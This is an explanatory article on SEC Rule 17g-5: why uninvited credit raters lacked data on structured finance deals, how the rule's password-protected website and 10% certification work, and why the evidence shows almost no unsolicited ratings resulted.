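# SEC Rule 17g-5 and unsolicited ratings of structured finance: why access to data did not produce independent ratings

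## Why did uninvited raters lack the data to rate structured deals?

Rule 17g-5 is a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation on conflicts of interest at credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Since June 2010, one paragraph of the rule has given rating agencies that the seller did not hire access to the data behind certain complex securities. According to the SEC, they can obtain the same information as a hired agency, at the same time. The SEC hoped they would use this data to publish their own ratings, which would expose any inflated ratings from hired agencies.

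That hope was based on an explanation of why such ratings did not already exist. Understanding that explanation requires some knowledge of how the securities work and who pays to have them rated.

### A pool of loans, cut into slices

Structured finance products are securities that pay investors out of a pool of assets such as mortgages or car loans. For example, a trust, which is a legal shell with no employees, might buy a pool of mortgages worth $100 million. It raises the money by selling securities to investors, and the borrowers' monthly payments then go through the trust to those investors.

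If the trust sold only one kind of security, every investor would carry the same risk. Instead it sells several classes, called tranches, which bear losses in a set order. Suppose there is a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a bottom tranche of $5 million. Losses eat up the bottom tranche first, then the middle one, and reach the senior tranche only when nothing is left beneath it. If the trust recovers half the value of each loan that defaults, the arithmetic looks like this:

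| Share of loans that default | Loss to the pool | Bottom tranche ($5m) loses | Middle tranche ($15m) loses | Senior tranche ($80m) loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $3m | $3m | nothing | nothing |
| 20% | $10m | $5m | $5m | nothing |
| 40% | $20m | $5m | $15m | nothing |
| 50% | $25m | $5m | $15m | $5m |

So four in ten borrowers can default before the senior investors lose any money, which is how a pool of fairly weak loans can back a security that looks very safe. Real deals work the same way but have more tranches and extra protections, such as a margin between the interest borrowers pay and the interest the trust owes investors.

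The arranger is the party that puts the deal together (the issuer, sponsor or underwriter, often an investment bank). It wants the senior tranche to be as large as possible, because senior investors accept the lowest interest. If the arranger moves $2 million from the middle tranche to the senior one, its funding gets cheaper, but the cushion under the senior tranche shrinks from $20 million to $18 million, and somebody has to judge whether that is still enough.

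### Ratings, and who pays for them

That somebody is a credit rating agency, or rater. A rating is an opinion on the likelihood that investors will not receive the interest and principal they are owed. Raters express it in letters, from AAA for the safest debt down to D. Debt rated BBB- or above (Baa3 on some raters' scales) counts as "investment grade" (Congressional Research Service, *Credit Rating Agencies*, 2024). In a structured deal, each tranche gets its own rating, though the lowest usually has none.

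The SEC's *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008) gives an example of how raters assigned these letters to mortgage deals. The rater runs a model of the loans under its harshest scenario. If the model predicts that 40% of the loans default and that the trust recovers half of their value, the pool loses 20%, so a tranche needs a cushion of at least 20% beneath it to earn an AAA (the 40% row of the table above). Milder scenarios set the cushions for AA and the grades below. If the arranger proposes only 18%, the analyst may conclude that the senior tranche deserves an AA. But the analyst has discretion and may also decide that something outside the model, such as the good record of the firm that collects the payments, makes 18% sufficient for an AAA, and those two percentage points can involve a lot of money.

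Some investors use ratings to assess risk, partly because the securities are so numerous and complicated. Others have less choice because a client's mandate or a regulation allows them to hold only debt above a certain grade. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings to set how much capital securities dealers must hold against their bonds. To specify whose ratings counted, it adopted the label "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO. The first three holders were Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the SEC never defined the term. Congress created a registration system in 2006, and by March 2024 ten raters were registered.

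The seller of a security usually pays for its rating, an arrangement called the issuer-pays model. The SEC's *Re-proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009) put issuer-paid ratings at over 98% of all outstanding NRSRO ratings. This creates a conflict of interest, because the seller wants a high rating and the rater wants to be hired for the seller's next deal.

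But companies also pay for the ratings of their own bonds, so the model alone cannot explain why structured finance was worse. In *Ratings Reform*, the legal scholar John Coffee (2011) attributes the difference to the small number of customers. When raters mainly graded corporate bonds, no client accounted for more than 1% of their business, since even a large company borrows in the bond market only occasionally. Structured deals came from a small group of investment banks that returned repeatedly. In 2007 the top six underwriters of mortgage-backed securities held more than half the market, and the top twelve held more than 80%. Such a bank could credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere. Coffee cites a former Moody's managing director, who told a Senate committee that a manager could lose his job over even a small loss of market share. Structured finance also made up 53% of Moody's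 revenue by early 2007, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

Arrangers could also shop for ratings. They took a proposed deal to several raters, collected preliminary views, and hired the two (sometimes the one) whose views they liked best. A rater typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, although some negotiated a smaller payment for abandoned work. A strict rater could do most of the analysis, lose most or all of the fee, and see its low opinion go unpublished. Even before getting preliminary views, arrangers could choose the loans and the cushions with a particular grade in mind because, as the SEC noted, they understood the raters' models well enough to do so.

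An unsolicited rating is one that a rater publishes without a request or payment from the issuer or arranger. A rater with no fee at stake can rate the senior tranche AA when the two hired firms have rated it AAA. Shopping for ratings does not help in this case, because the arranger cannot leave that opinion out.

### What the outsider could not see

An uninvited rater can form a defensible opinion of a listed company from public documents, though a hired rater may learn more from private meetings with management. The company must publish audited accounts every year and further figures each quarter. It also has a trading history, competitors to compare it with and usually a share price.

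A new trust has no past accounts to read because it is created for the deal, and its prospects depend almost entirely on the loans it is about to buy. To rate it, a rater needs the "loan tape", a file (often a spreadsheet) that lists each loan's size and type, the borrower's credit score, the property's location and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. Raters looked at between 40 and 60 characteristics of each loan. They also needed the legal documents that set out the "waterfall", the order in which cash reaches the tranches. A rater cannot estimate how many loans will default without the tape, or work out which investors will bear the losses without the waterfall.

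Summary figures are a poor substitute for data on each loan, because two pools with the same average could have very different losses. Suppose the average loan in each of two pools equals 80% of the value of the house. In the first pool, every loan is at 80%. In the second, half the loans are at 60% and half are at 100%. If house prices fall by 15%, nobody in the first pool owes more than the house is worth, but half the borrowers in the second do.

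The arranger sent all this only to the raters it was considering or had hired. Outsiders could still learn something from a prospectus, because since 2004 the SEC's disclosure rules for asset-backed securities had called for a description of the pool's material characteristics, the structure of the deal and its main protections. Accordingly, when the SEC (2009) adopted the final rule that November, it wrote that "some of the information" behind a structured rating was generally not public. Its February text had called the information as a whole generally non-public.

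The gap also narrowed once a deal had closed. Raters continue to monitor a security after it is issued and update its rating based on how the loans perform, which is known as surveillance. Trepp, a firm that sells data on commercial mortgage securities, told the SEC that anyone could already buy surveillance information from vendors, though Trepp had a commercial interest in saying so. If outsiders could buy performance data on existing deals and still seldom rated them, something besides secrecy was holding them back. At most, secrecy explains the lack of independent ratings before the sale, when an investor deciding whether to buy would have the most use for one.

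Time was also short before the sale. Arrangers could add or remove loans while the raters were working, and each change meant a new tape. The legal documents also went through drafts. A hired rater saw each version as it came out. The SEC reasoned that an outsider who received only the final set might get it shortly before the hired rater published, with little chance to finish its own analysis before investors bought.

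Unlike a company issuing corporate debt, which cannot quickly replace its factories with better ones, an arranger that learns its deal will get a lower rating than it wanted can change the loans or the size of the tranches and submit a revised deal. The final terms therefore depended partly on private exchanges between the arranger and its raters, and an outsider saw neither the first proposal nor the objections to it.

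### The failure of 2007–2008 and the lesson regulators took

American house prices stopped rising in 2006 and then fell, and defaults rose on subprime mortgages, which were roughly loans to borrowers with weak credit or limited paperwork. According to figures the SEC collected, by February 2008 Moody's had downgraded at least one tranche in 94.2% of the subprime mortgage deals it had rated in 2006, and 53.7% of all the tranches in those deals.

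The damage spread through collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), structured products backed by pools of other debt securities, which in this period were often tranches of mortgage deals. Raters assessed a CDO mainly from the existing ratings of those securities and did not examine the underlying loans, so an inflated mortgage rating carried over into the CDO's rating. Coffee quotes an estimate that 36% of the CDOs built on US asset-backed securities had defaulted by July 2008. Corporate bond ratings had no comparable collapse.

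People still disagree about why the ratings failed, and the answer affects how much an outsider could have helped. Coffee mainly blames conflicts of interest. He points out that the share of subprime loans with little or no documentation rose from 28.5% in 2001 to 50.8% in 2006, and that ratings did not change to reflect it. On this view, the raters already had evidence of the problem in their files, and an independent rater with the same files could have warned of it. The raters' defenders answer that the raters made an honest mistake about house prices, as did many respected observers. If that is right, an outsider with the same tape and the same outlook on housing would probably have made the same mistake. But Coffee also notes that the raters did not verify the facts they fed into their models, so a second rater using the same unverified tape would have relied on any false information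 in it.

The SEC aimed mainly at the conflict of interest and treated the detection of simple inaccuracy or incompetence as a side benefit. It reasoned, in the February 2009 proposal and again in the final rule, that hired raters relied on information other raters could not see, which made it hard for the others to rate the deals. "As a result", the SEC wrote, structured products frequently came to market with ratings from only one or two firms, all chosen and paid by the arranger.

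The contrast with corporate debt makes this plausible but does not prove it, because the two markets differed in more than the secrecy of their data. For example, investors in subprime deals typically considered only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Still, the SEC singled out secrecy as the obstacle, and a disclosure rule could remove it. The SEC expected that once other raters had the data, some would publish ratings, and hired raters would find it easier to resist an arranger's pressure because a favour to a client could now come to light.

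## What does the rule require, and how did it take that form?

The SEC's first version of the rule, proposed in June 2008, would have barred a rating agency from issuing a structured finance rating paid for by an arranger unless the information behind the rating was disclosed to a reasonably broad audience. The SEC later explained that it had wanted other rating agencies and academics to be able to analyse a deal at the same time as the hired agency.

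The timetable in that draft did not really allow this. For securities sold without SEC registration, investors and rating agencies would have received the data on the day the arranger set the price, and the public on the first business day after the sale closed. By pricing day, a hired rater may have been through several versions of the loan tape. The raters Egan-Jones and Realpoint asked to receive the data earlier, one of them two weeks before pricing and the other six. The draft also left open whether the rater or the arranger should release the data.

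### Why the circle narrowed

The SEC received 38 letters about this part of the proposal, and most opposed it or raised serious legal and practical questions. Banks and trade associations objected that the data was proprietary. Several warned that arrangers would react by telling the raters less, which would make the ratings worse.

The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over misstatements in the documents used to sell a security. Commenters also feared that releasing loan tapes to investors would expose arrangers to the same kind of lawsuit, even though arrangers prepare the tapes for rating analysts and don't intend them as sales material. One law firm added that investors might misread the data without an accompanying offering document.

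In their letters, DBRS (a Canadian rater), the American Securitization Forum (a trade association) and CreditSights (a research firm) proposed giving the data only to registered raters that wanted to issue an unsolicited rating. These raters would keep it confidential, as the hired raters did.

The re-proposal of February 2009 adopted this idea, which shut out investors, academics and unregistered rating agencies. The SEC conceded that investors might benefit from seeing the data, but thought it should deal with this through its disclosure rules under the Securities Act. It had no authority to examine unregistered rating agencies, so it could not check whether they were using the data only to produce ratings. It hoped the prospect of access would persuade some of them to register. Academics would have posed the same problem, since the SEC does not inspect universities either.

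Registered raters, which still qualified for access, got much more than the first draft had offered. They would receive the data when the hired rater did, including every version of the loan tape and the legal documents. But only ten raters were registered at the time, and the SEC estimated that the three largest accounted for 97% of structured finance ratings. Limiting access to registered raters therefore excluded academics, who had no fees to win from arrangers, and kept the firms that arrangers were already hiring.

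The SEC adopted the re-proposal in November 2009 with few changes and gave raters and arrangers until 2 June 2010 to comply.

### What the SEC expected, and what others predicted

The SEC was counting on outside ratings to have two effects. Lower outside ratings would expose a hired rater that had been too generous, and the prospect of such ratings would help a hired rater resist pressure from the arranger. The first effect is possible only on deals that an outsider has rated.

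Deterrence can work with unsolicited ratings on only a few deals, provided that hired raters think one of their own deals could be next. But it does need some, because a hired rater that has never seen an unsolicited rating has little reason to worry about one.

In 2008 many commenters doubted that the rule would increase competition. Some said outsiders would get the information too late to publish a timely rating, or would understand the deal less well than the hired rater and so rate it inaccurately. Giving outsiders access at the same time as the hired rater addressed the timing problem, but it did less to help them understand the deal, since they would still be reading files without having taken part in conversations about it.

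The second round of comments was more favorable, and a majority of the nineteen commenters who addressed the re-proposed rule supported it in general terms. Egan-Jones predicted "true competition", and RiskMetrics, a firm that sold risk analysis, welcomed a "level playing field". DBRS supported the idea of access but warned that one of the conditions, a minimum number of ratings, could have a chilling effect.

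Japan Credit Rating Agency predicted that a rater that had not been hired would use the data to work out the most favourable rating it could justify, then offer that rating to the arranger in the hope of replacing the hired rater. Moody's worried about a different kind of ratings shopping, in which arrangers would favour whichever rater asked for the least information, because they would have to share anything they gave it with other raters.

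The SEC accepted that a rater the arranger had not hired might inflate its rating to win future business, but gave three reasons why this was less of a concern. A companion rule would require raters to publish their rating histories, so investors could see which ones had been too generous. Raters paid by subscribers, who have no need to please arrangers, would also have access to the data. And an arranger that shopped for a high rating would still face the possibility of lower unsolicited ones. The third reason holds only if someone issues those ratings, which was in doubt.

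In its paperwork estimates, the SEC expected about 30 raters to register eventually and assumed that all 30 would sign up for access every year. It asked for comments on this assumption and got none.

### One deal, from hiring to sale

Suppose that in autumn 2011 a bank wants to sell $400 million of securities backed by car loans. It plans to hire one firm, Rater A, to rate them. Rater B is also registered with the SEC and rates car-loan deals, but the bank has not approached it.

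The rule applies directly only to raters, which must obtain commitments from arrangers, as the securities lawyer Angela Ulum explained to issuers shortly before the compliance date. The SEC wrote the program into its conflict-of-interest rule, under a law that lets it prohibit raters' conflicts or make raters disclose and manage them. Taking an arranger's money to rate a structured product is one such conflict, and a rater may do so only on certain conditions. A summary by the law firm Chapman lists three: the hired rater must keep a list of the deals it is working on, give qualifying outsiders free access to it, and obtain certain promises from the arranger.

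The promises come first in practice, because Rater A cannot lawfully issue the rating without them. The bank must make them in writing, and the SEC expected them to become a standard part of the rating contract. In outline, the bank promises to:

- keep a password-protected website that shows which information is current
- let in any registered rater that presents the right certification
- post everything it gives Rater A for the initial rating, at the same time as it gives it
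- do the same with everything it gives Rater A for surveillance.

The last two promises are the posting requirements. They also cover information that the arranger pays someone else to deliver. Realpoint had pointed out that trustees and loan servicers supply much of the data on a deal, and the SEC added words to the final rule so that an arranger could not avoid posting information by sending it through one of them.

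Several commenters, including Moody's and Fitch, complained that this arrangement made raters police their own clients. The SEC replied that Rater A does not have to enforce the bank's promises, but its reliance on them must be reasonable. If the bank's website crashes for an afternoon, Rater A is probably safe. If the bank repeatedly fails to post documents and does not promptly correct this, Rater A can no longer reasonably rely on the promises and would break the rule by rating the bank's deals. The bank therefore risks losing access to ratings, but a firm it is paying makes the first decision about whether to withhold them.

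Once the work starts, Rater A adds the deal to a list on its own password-protected website. The entry gives the type of security, the issuer's name, the date the rating process began and the address of the bank's website, but no loan data. DBRS had suggested that arrangers notify the other raters by e-mail, but S&P objected to making raters alert firms that might have no interest in a deal. The SEC encouraged alerts without requiring them, so Rater B has to keep checking every hired rater's list.

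To see the list, Rater B must furnish a certification to the SEC each calendar year, with copies to the raters and arrangers whose websites it wants to use. In it, Rater B promises to use the websites only to determine or monitor ratings, to keep what it finds confidential, and to rate a minimum share of the securities it examines. The SEC does not publish these certifications.

Rater B spots the car-loan deal and goes to the bank's website. The bank may make it click "Agree" on a confidentiality agreement, but may not use such a step to discourage access. The site holds the loan tape that Rater A received. If the bank later replaces 300 loans that Rater A disliked and sends it a new tape, the bank must post the new tape at the same time, leave the old one up, and mark which one is current. The bank may send files directly to Rater A and leave Rater B to download its own copies, but it may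 not give Rater A a searchable spreadsheet and post a scanned printout for everyone else.

The American Securitization Forum and another trade association wanted the hired rater to run this website instead. The SEC made the arranger responsible for it because a deal may have two hired raters, and one may ask for more information than the other. With a single site, a rater with access to it can see everything that either hired rater received.

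Because every version stays up, Rater B can follow the changes as they happen instead of starting from the final set. It can see that the bank removed 300 loans, though it may have to guess why.

### Conversations, and what an outsider may not ask

Rater A's analysts also talk to the bank. In February 2009 the SEC wrote that it intended the posting requirements to cover only written information, and that it would check whether arrangers started sharing information orally to avoid posting it. It thought arrangers would gain little by doing so, because outsiders would then rate the deal without all the facts and might have to change their ratings more often when the loans performed unexpectedly.

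That argument describes a weak safeguard. It assumes that outsiders will publish ratings and that an arranger trying to sell a deal this month cares about a possible downgrade next year.

The final rule refers to "all information" that the arranger provides for the rating. Moody's argued that this would discourage issuers from speaking to raters. The SEC answered that it did not mean to change what arrangers told hired raters, but it accepted that arrangers would probably put in writing some of what they had previously said by phone. It welcomed this because analysts could consult a document instead of relying on memory, and examiners could later check how the rater reached its conclusion.

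The SEC did not fully close the gap. It had asked whether arrangers should promise to post any material information they gave a hired rater. All three commenters who addressed the question said yes, but the SEC decided that the existing promises were enough.

The SEC also declined Realpoint's request to let outsiders question the arranger, saying that making arrangers answer went beyond the scope of the rule. So if Rater B notices that a tenth of the loans have no recorded income, it can ask the bank for an explanation but has no right to a reply. If Rater A asks and the bank answers in a document, the bank has to post that document, so Rater B may still benefit.

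### Ratings for subscribers only

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") was also an obstacle to the program. It generally requires an issuer that gives important non-public information to certain market participants to give it to the public as well. Rating agencies already had an exception, but it applied only if the agency made its ratings public.

This did not suit raters such as Egan-Jones, which sold their ratings to subscribers, or raters that looked at a deal and decided not to rate it. The SEC therefore widened the exception in November 2009 to cover any registered rater using the program, whether or not it published anything.

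S&P and Moody's objected that a rater could now use an arranger's confidential data and share its conclusions only with paying clients. The SEC pointed out that registered raters must have procedures against misuse of such information, and that the certification requires them to keep it confidential. It also expected the hired rater's opinion to be public in any case. Publishing that opinion does not fully meet the objection, because the program existed to produce a second opinion that could contradict it. If only subscribers can read the second opinion, only they will see any disagreement the SEC hoped to expose.

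The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, ordered the SEC to remove Regulation FD's exception for rating agencies, and the SEC did so that autumn. The program continued because Regulation FD also lets an issuer share information with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential. A click-through agreement on the arranger's website can satisfy this condition.

### The ten-percent condition

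The minimum share of ratings in the certification is the part that DBRS had warned about. Under the regulation, a rater promises to "determine and maintain credit ratings for at least 10% of the issued securities" whose data it accesses on arrangers' websites. The promise applies only "if it accesses such information for 10 or more" of them in the calendar year. In numbers:

| Issued securities examined in the year | Ratings the rater must produce |
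|---|---|
| 9 | none |
| 10 | 1 |
| 25 | 3 (two would be only 8%) |
| 40 | 4 |
| 200 | 20 |

Rater B can therefore examine up to nine securities every year without rating any, but if it examines a tenth in the same year, it must rate one of them.

The word "issued" excludes securities that never reach the market. If Rater B studies twelve securities and arrangers abandon three of them, only nine count, so it has no obligation to rate any. Looking through the hired raters' lists does not count either, because the condition refers only to information on the arrangers' own websites.

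How to count a deal with several tranches is less clear. The certification counts securities, and each tranche is a security, so two deals with five tranches each would bring Rater B to ten. But in its commentary, the SEC sometimes describes the condition as 10% of the "deals" a rater examines. If deals are counted instead, Rater B would be at two, far below the threshold of ten.

The SEC imposed the condition because a rater could use the data for other purposes, such as studying how arrangers structure a competitor's deals, without ever intending to rate one. The SEC wanted some evidence that the rater was there to produce ratings. But it did not want to set the share so high that a firm would have to rate securities it did not understand, since a rater might open a file and find a kind of asset it had no method for rating. In February the SEC had asked about alternatives between 2% and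 50%, but it kept its original figure.

DBRS proposed dropping the minimum and having raters keep a record of each deal they opened, which examiners could inspect. The SEC preferred to keep the minimum because, without one, raters might visit the websites for reasons other than producing ratings. It reasoned that the requirement would not deter a rater that intended to produce ratings, and it promised to monitor the effect closely.

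The certification also covers past use, which is how the condition is enforced. Each year Rater B must state either how many securities it examined in the last year it used the program and how many of them it rated, or that it accessed information fewer than ten times in the year just ended. Suppose it examines 40 securities in 2011 and rates three, one short of the minimum. Hired raters and arrangers then no longer have to give it access in 2012. Under the SEC's own example, Rater B could return in 2013, after a year without access. A rater with a good reason for falling short can also ask the SEC for relief.

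### After the sale

When Rater A publishes its rating, it can take the car-loan deal off its list. The bank has to keep its website up, because the fourth promise covers the surveillance data that Rater A continues to receive. For a mortgage deal, this data would typically include the trustee's reports, which show how many borrowers are 30, 60 or 90 days behind, how many have defaulted and how much the trust has recovered. The SEC expected arrangers to post such data every month, and these monthly postings accounted for most of the hours in its estimate of the rule's burden.

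Rater B needs these reports if it has issued a rating, because it has promised to maintain its ratings as well as determine them. But the bank has promised to share only what it supplies to Rater A, directly or through a contractor. If Rater A buys performance data from an outside vendor, Rater B has to buy its own.

In August 2014, to carry out another part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC added a fifth promise, that the arranger will post any Form ABS Due Diligence-15E on its website promptly after receiving it. Arrangers often hire outside firms to check loans before a sale, for example by comparing the loan tape with the borrowers' original paperwork. These firms must now describe their work and findings on this form, which is a standard certificate.

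This partly addresses Coffee's complaint that raters never verified the facts they fed into their models. Rater B can now see what a checking firm found, which is better than trusting the tape. But the program does not require the arranger to hire a checking firm, and when the arranger does hire one, it is again the paying client.

### Deals sold outside the United States

These requirements do not apply to many foreign deals. Objections to including such deals began with the first draft, when S&P, Moody's, Fitch and the Japanese rater R&I warned that disclosure could break foreign laws or put them at a disadvantage against rivals the SEC did not regulate. R&I said it would have to give up its SEC registration for some types of rating if it had to disclose data on offshore offerings.

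In May 2010, shortly before the compliance date, the SEC granted a temporary exemption. It applies when the issuer is not a US person and the hired rater has a reasonable basis to conclude that all offers and sales will take place outside the United States. The SEC renewed it several times and made it permanent in August 2019. A Spanish bank that sells mortgage securities only to European investors can therefore hire a registered rater without setting up a website for other raters. If the bank plans to offer one tranche to investors in New York, the exemption does not apply and its rater needs the full set of promises.

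## How many unsolicited ratings did the program produce?

The highest known count is two unsolicited ratings, from a trade-group letter of August 2011 that did not name them. The program had begun a little over a year earlier. Later sources give either zero or no figure.

A non-hired rater has to request access and then open the files on particular deals before it can publish a rating. It might send in its certification every January and never look at a deal, or it might open the files on 200 securities with one certification. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to the number of files opened, and neither measures how many ratings were published.

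### Who can count what

Outsiders cannot measure requests because they never see the certifications. The SEC says in its *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, a 2024 filing that estimates the rule's burden, that it does not make the certifications public and does not expect arrangers to do so.

Outsiders also cannot see how many files raters open, because the files are on the arrangers' password-protected websites. An arranger can check who has logged in to its own site but not to a competitor's. The SEC gets a partial total from the past use that raters report in their certifications, but the certifications are not published.

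Ratings should be easier to count, because a rating agency that disagrees with its rivals usually wants people to know. Agencies that show their ratings only to subscribers are an exception.

The SEC's paperwork estimates don't measure how often raters used the program. In 2024 the SEC estimated six certifications a year, at two hours each, by counting every rater registered to rate asset-backed securities, whether or not it had ever asked for a password.

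### Two ratings in 2011

The earliest figures are in the American Securitization Forum and Australian Securitisation Forum's *Request for Permanent Extraterritoriality Exemption from Requirements of Rules 17g-5 and 17g-7* (2011), a letter to SEC staff. The American group had surveyed its members, who included issuers, investors and rating agencies. It knew of "only a small handful of transactions" in the whole US market where anyone had accessed an arranger's website, and "only two ratings" by non-hired raters that had resulted from the rule. The groups did not report how many members replied, which raters were involved or which deals they rated. Both ratings could be from the same deal, since each tranche is rated separately.

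The two groups wanted the SEC to exempt foreign deals permanently, and they began their case by arguing that the rule had failed in the United States. The fewer unsolicited ratings it had produced, the stronger that argument was. If their figure of two is wrong, it is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The survey also suggests, though only weakly, that most raters never opened the files, rather than opening many and then deciding against a rating. If "a small handful" means about five deals, two ratings is well above the one in ten that the certification requires. But both numbers are tiny, and the first is a guess.

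One early fear about the program was that outsiders would use the data to pitch favourable ratings to arrangers, as Japan Credit Rating Agency had predicted. Raters doing this on any scale would have opened many files without publishing unsolicited ratings. Arrangers saw hardly anyone open files in the first year, which is evidence against that fear.

The letter's third claim, that "very few" non-hired raters had requested access, is hard to interpret because the pool was so small. Only ten raters were registered when the SEC designed the program, so a deal with two hired raters left at most eight others. "Very few" could mean one of those eight or three, and three would be a respectable share.

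### One sentence, repeated until 2018

A year later, the two groups made another *Request for Permanent Extraterritoriality Exemption from Requirements of Rule 17g-5* (2012). It kept the "very few" sentence almost unchanged but dropped the survey and the two ratings without explanation.

By 2017 a different American trade group, the Structured Finance Industry Group, was writing jointly with the Australian Securitisation Forum. Their *Request for Permanent Extraterritoriality Exemption from Requirements of Rule 17g-5* (2017) repeats the 2012 sentence word for word, and their *Comments to Proposed Amendments to Codify Exemption to Credit Rating Agency Rule* (2018) repeats it again, still without figures.

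The SEC then cited the 2018 letter when it made the foreign exemption permanent. In *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019), it reported the claim that very few raters had requested access. The SEC neither endorsed nor disputed this claim, but directed its staff to look further into how well the program worked for deals outside the exemption.

The claim there repeats a sentence from 2012, and its substance goes back to 2011, but a reader could easily mistake it for a new report on eight years of experience. It may still have been true in 2018. The SEC held the certifications and could have checked, so a trade group would have taken some risk in telling the agency something its files contradicted. But the four letters amount to little more than one early observation, repeated by people who wanted the same exemption each time.

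According to *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*, a summary of staff findings from around 2013, some raters were publishing unsolicited commentary on other raters' ratings, which is not the same as issuing their own ratings.

### What the raters and the SEC answered in 2019

In 2019 the Wall Street Journal looked into the program, and both the raters and the SEC gave answers. ABI's *SEC Fix for Conflicts of Interest at Credit-Ratings Firms Has Failed*, a summary of the article on the American Bankruptcy Institute's website, reports them:

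| Who answered | Answer | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, to a public records request | A "thorough search" of its records found no examples | Since the program began |
| Moody's, S&P, Fitch, Kroll | They have produced none under the rule | Since the program began |
| DBRS, Morningstar | They produced none in 2019 and do not expect to | 2019 and after |

The SEC declined to answer questions about the program, but its reply to the records request is still the best single piece of evidence that the program produced no unsolicited ratings. The agency wrote the rule and would have welcomed an example of such a rating. It also examines the registered raters every year and receives their certifications. Any count in its staff reports would have been among the records too.

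The statements from Moody's, S&P, Fitch and Kroll are nearly as reliable, because a firm has little reason to deny publishing something, particularly when a client or competitor could produce the document.

DBRS and Morningstar, which had recently merged, gave a narrower answer that does not cover June 2010 to the end of 2018. They may not have wanted to vouch for more than eight years of records at two firms, or they may have had unsolicited ratings to report from that period. DBRS had helped propose the program, so it is a plausible user.

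The SEC listed seven raters registered for asset-backed securities that year. The table includes six of them. ABI's summary has no answer from the seventh, A.M. Best, which specializes in insurance companies.

Moody's, S&P, Fitch and Kroll have ruled themselves out as issuers of the two 2011 ratings. If those ratings were real, the remaining possible issuers are DBRS, Morningstar, A.M. Best, or a firm that was no longer registered for structured products by 2019. This list rests only on elimination, and no source identifies either rating.

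ABI reports that a trade association and a committee of bond investors that advised the SEC also saw little evidence of unsolicited ratings. Investors were the intended audience for these ratings. If a rater did publish a dissenting opinion and investors close to the SEC never heard of it, it can't have done much to expose an inflated rating.

### The claims since then

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting information, and they have to explain what the information is for. In its 2024 supporting statement, the SEC did not cite a single unsolicited rating, though it wrote that the program "facilitates the potential issuance of unsolicited ratings" and warned that such ratings might be difficult or impossible without it.

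Most recently, three trade groups whose members include property lenders, mortgage banks and securities firms wrote that they were aware of no unsolicited rating since the rule took effect in 2010 (CRE Finance Council, Mortgage Bankers Association and SIFMA, *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act*, 2025). They also knew of no investor who had asked an outside rater for a competing rating on an existing deal. They added that arrangers kept posting the data but non-hired raters did not use it.

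The petitioners want the SEC to repeal the posting requirements, which cost their members money, so they too have a reason to undercount unsolicited ratings. They consulted issuers, servicers and rating agencies but report no survey and no login figures. Their account of how the program has worked is also specific to commercial property.

That may explain why the petitioners found none where the securitization groups had found two. The 2011 survey covered the whole US market, and the two ratings could have been on car loans or credit card debt. Or the petitioners may not have known about a letter from fourteen years earlier. They say only that they are "aware of no such unsolicited ratings", which would be honest in either case.

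### How many chances were there?

Two ratings would mean something different in a market with twenty deals a year than in one with thousands. The SEC estimates that about 1,480 new deals a year are subject to the program, an average for 2021 to 2023, and that about two raters work on each. With six raters registered for asset-backed securities, that leaves four outsiders per deal:

1,480 deals × (6 − 2) raters = 5,920 openings a year

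This total is calculated from the SEC's estimates; the SEC did not publish it. It is an upper limit, because not every rater has a method for every kind of asset. Without A.M. Best, for example, the total drops to 4,440. Nobody expected outsiders to rate everything, but if they had taken up one opening in a hundred, they would have published about 59 ratings a year, and arrangers and investors would almost certainly have noticed.

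Outsiders can also rate older deals. The SEC estimates that about 9,250 deals are under surveillance, and the figure of 5,920 does not include them.

Two outside ratings is a very small number even for a deterrent, which might not need many. If outsiders had rated two separate deals a year in a market of 1,480 deals, a hired rater would have faced a competing opinion on about one deal in 740. An analyst under pressure from a client would probably not worry much about those odds, and nothing suggests that outsiders issued ratings even that often after 2011.

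### None, or almost none?

The 2011 letter reports two ratings, and the people who wrote it had a strong incentive to report fewer, so it is too strong to say that the program produced none. The letter is in the rule's comment file on the SEC's website, so the "thorough search" of 2019 either missed it or passed over it because it gave no names. The agency's statement that it "did not locate or identify" any examples is consistent with either explanation.

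The SEC could also have found no ratings even if a few existed, because a rater that opens the files on fewer than ten securities in a year does not have to report figures. If a firm opened the files on three securities in 2010 and rated two of them, its certification would not have to include either number.

Few ratings could have gone unreported because of this gap. Moody's, S&P, Fitch and Kroll say they produced none, which leaves three of the seven raters on the SEC's 2019 list. Each could have examined at most nine securities a year without reporting a number. If the three had rated every security they examined, they would have produced at most 27 ratings a year, less than half a percent of the 5,920 openings. Firms that left the field before 2019 could have produced some more. This calculation assumes that raters filled in their certifications truthfully and that the SEC's search included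 those certifications.

The evidence supports saying that the program produced almost no published ratings. It is weaker on requests and opened files, because after 2011 it consists of trade groups' statements that there were very few or none. The SEC could settle most of the uncertainty by publishing yearly totals from the certifications, without naming any rater.

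## Who could have issued the ratings, and who would have paid?

Only registered raters can use the program, and few of them rate structured products. In 2019, seven were registered to rate asset-backed securities. The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* shows that Morningstar's registration was withdrawn that December, after the merger with DBRS, and by the end of 2024 six raters remained. The SEC registered another rater in January 2026, so the number may have changed.

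The six differ greatly in size, according to figures from SEC staff:

| Rater | Structured ratings outstanding, end of 2023 | Share | Asset-backed deals rated in 2023 (of 436) | Conduit deals rated in 2023 (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 51,256 | 27% | 183 | 13 |
| DBRS | 42,751 | 23% | 80 | 0 |
| S&P | 37,720 | 20% | 206 | 13 |
| Fitch | 36,382 | 20% | 171 | 26 |
| Kroll | 18,315 | 10% | 141 | 26 |
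| A.M. Best | 8 | under 0.01% | inactive | inactive |

The 436 asset-backed deals exclude mortgage securities. Conduit deals pool mortgages on many commercial properties. DBRS's total looks large partly because it moved many ratings into this class from its government class in 2023.

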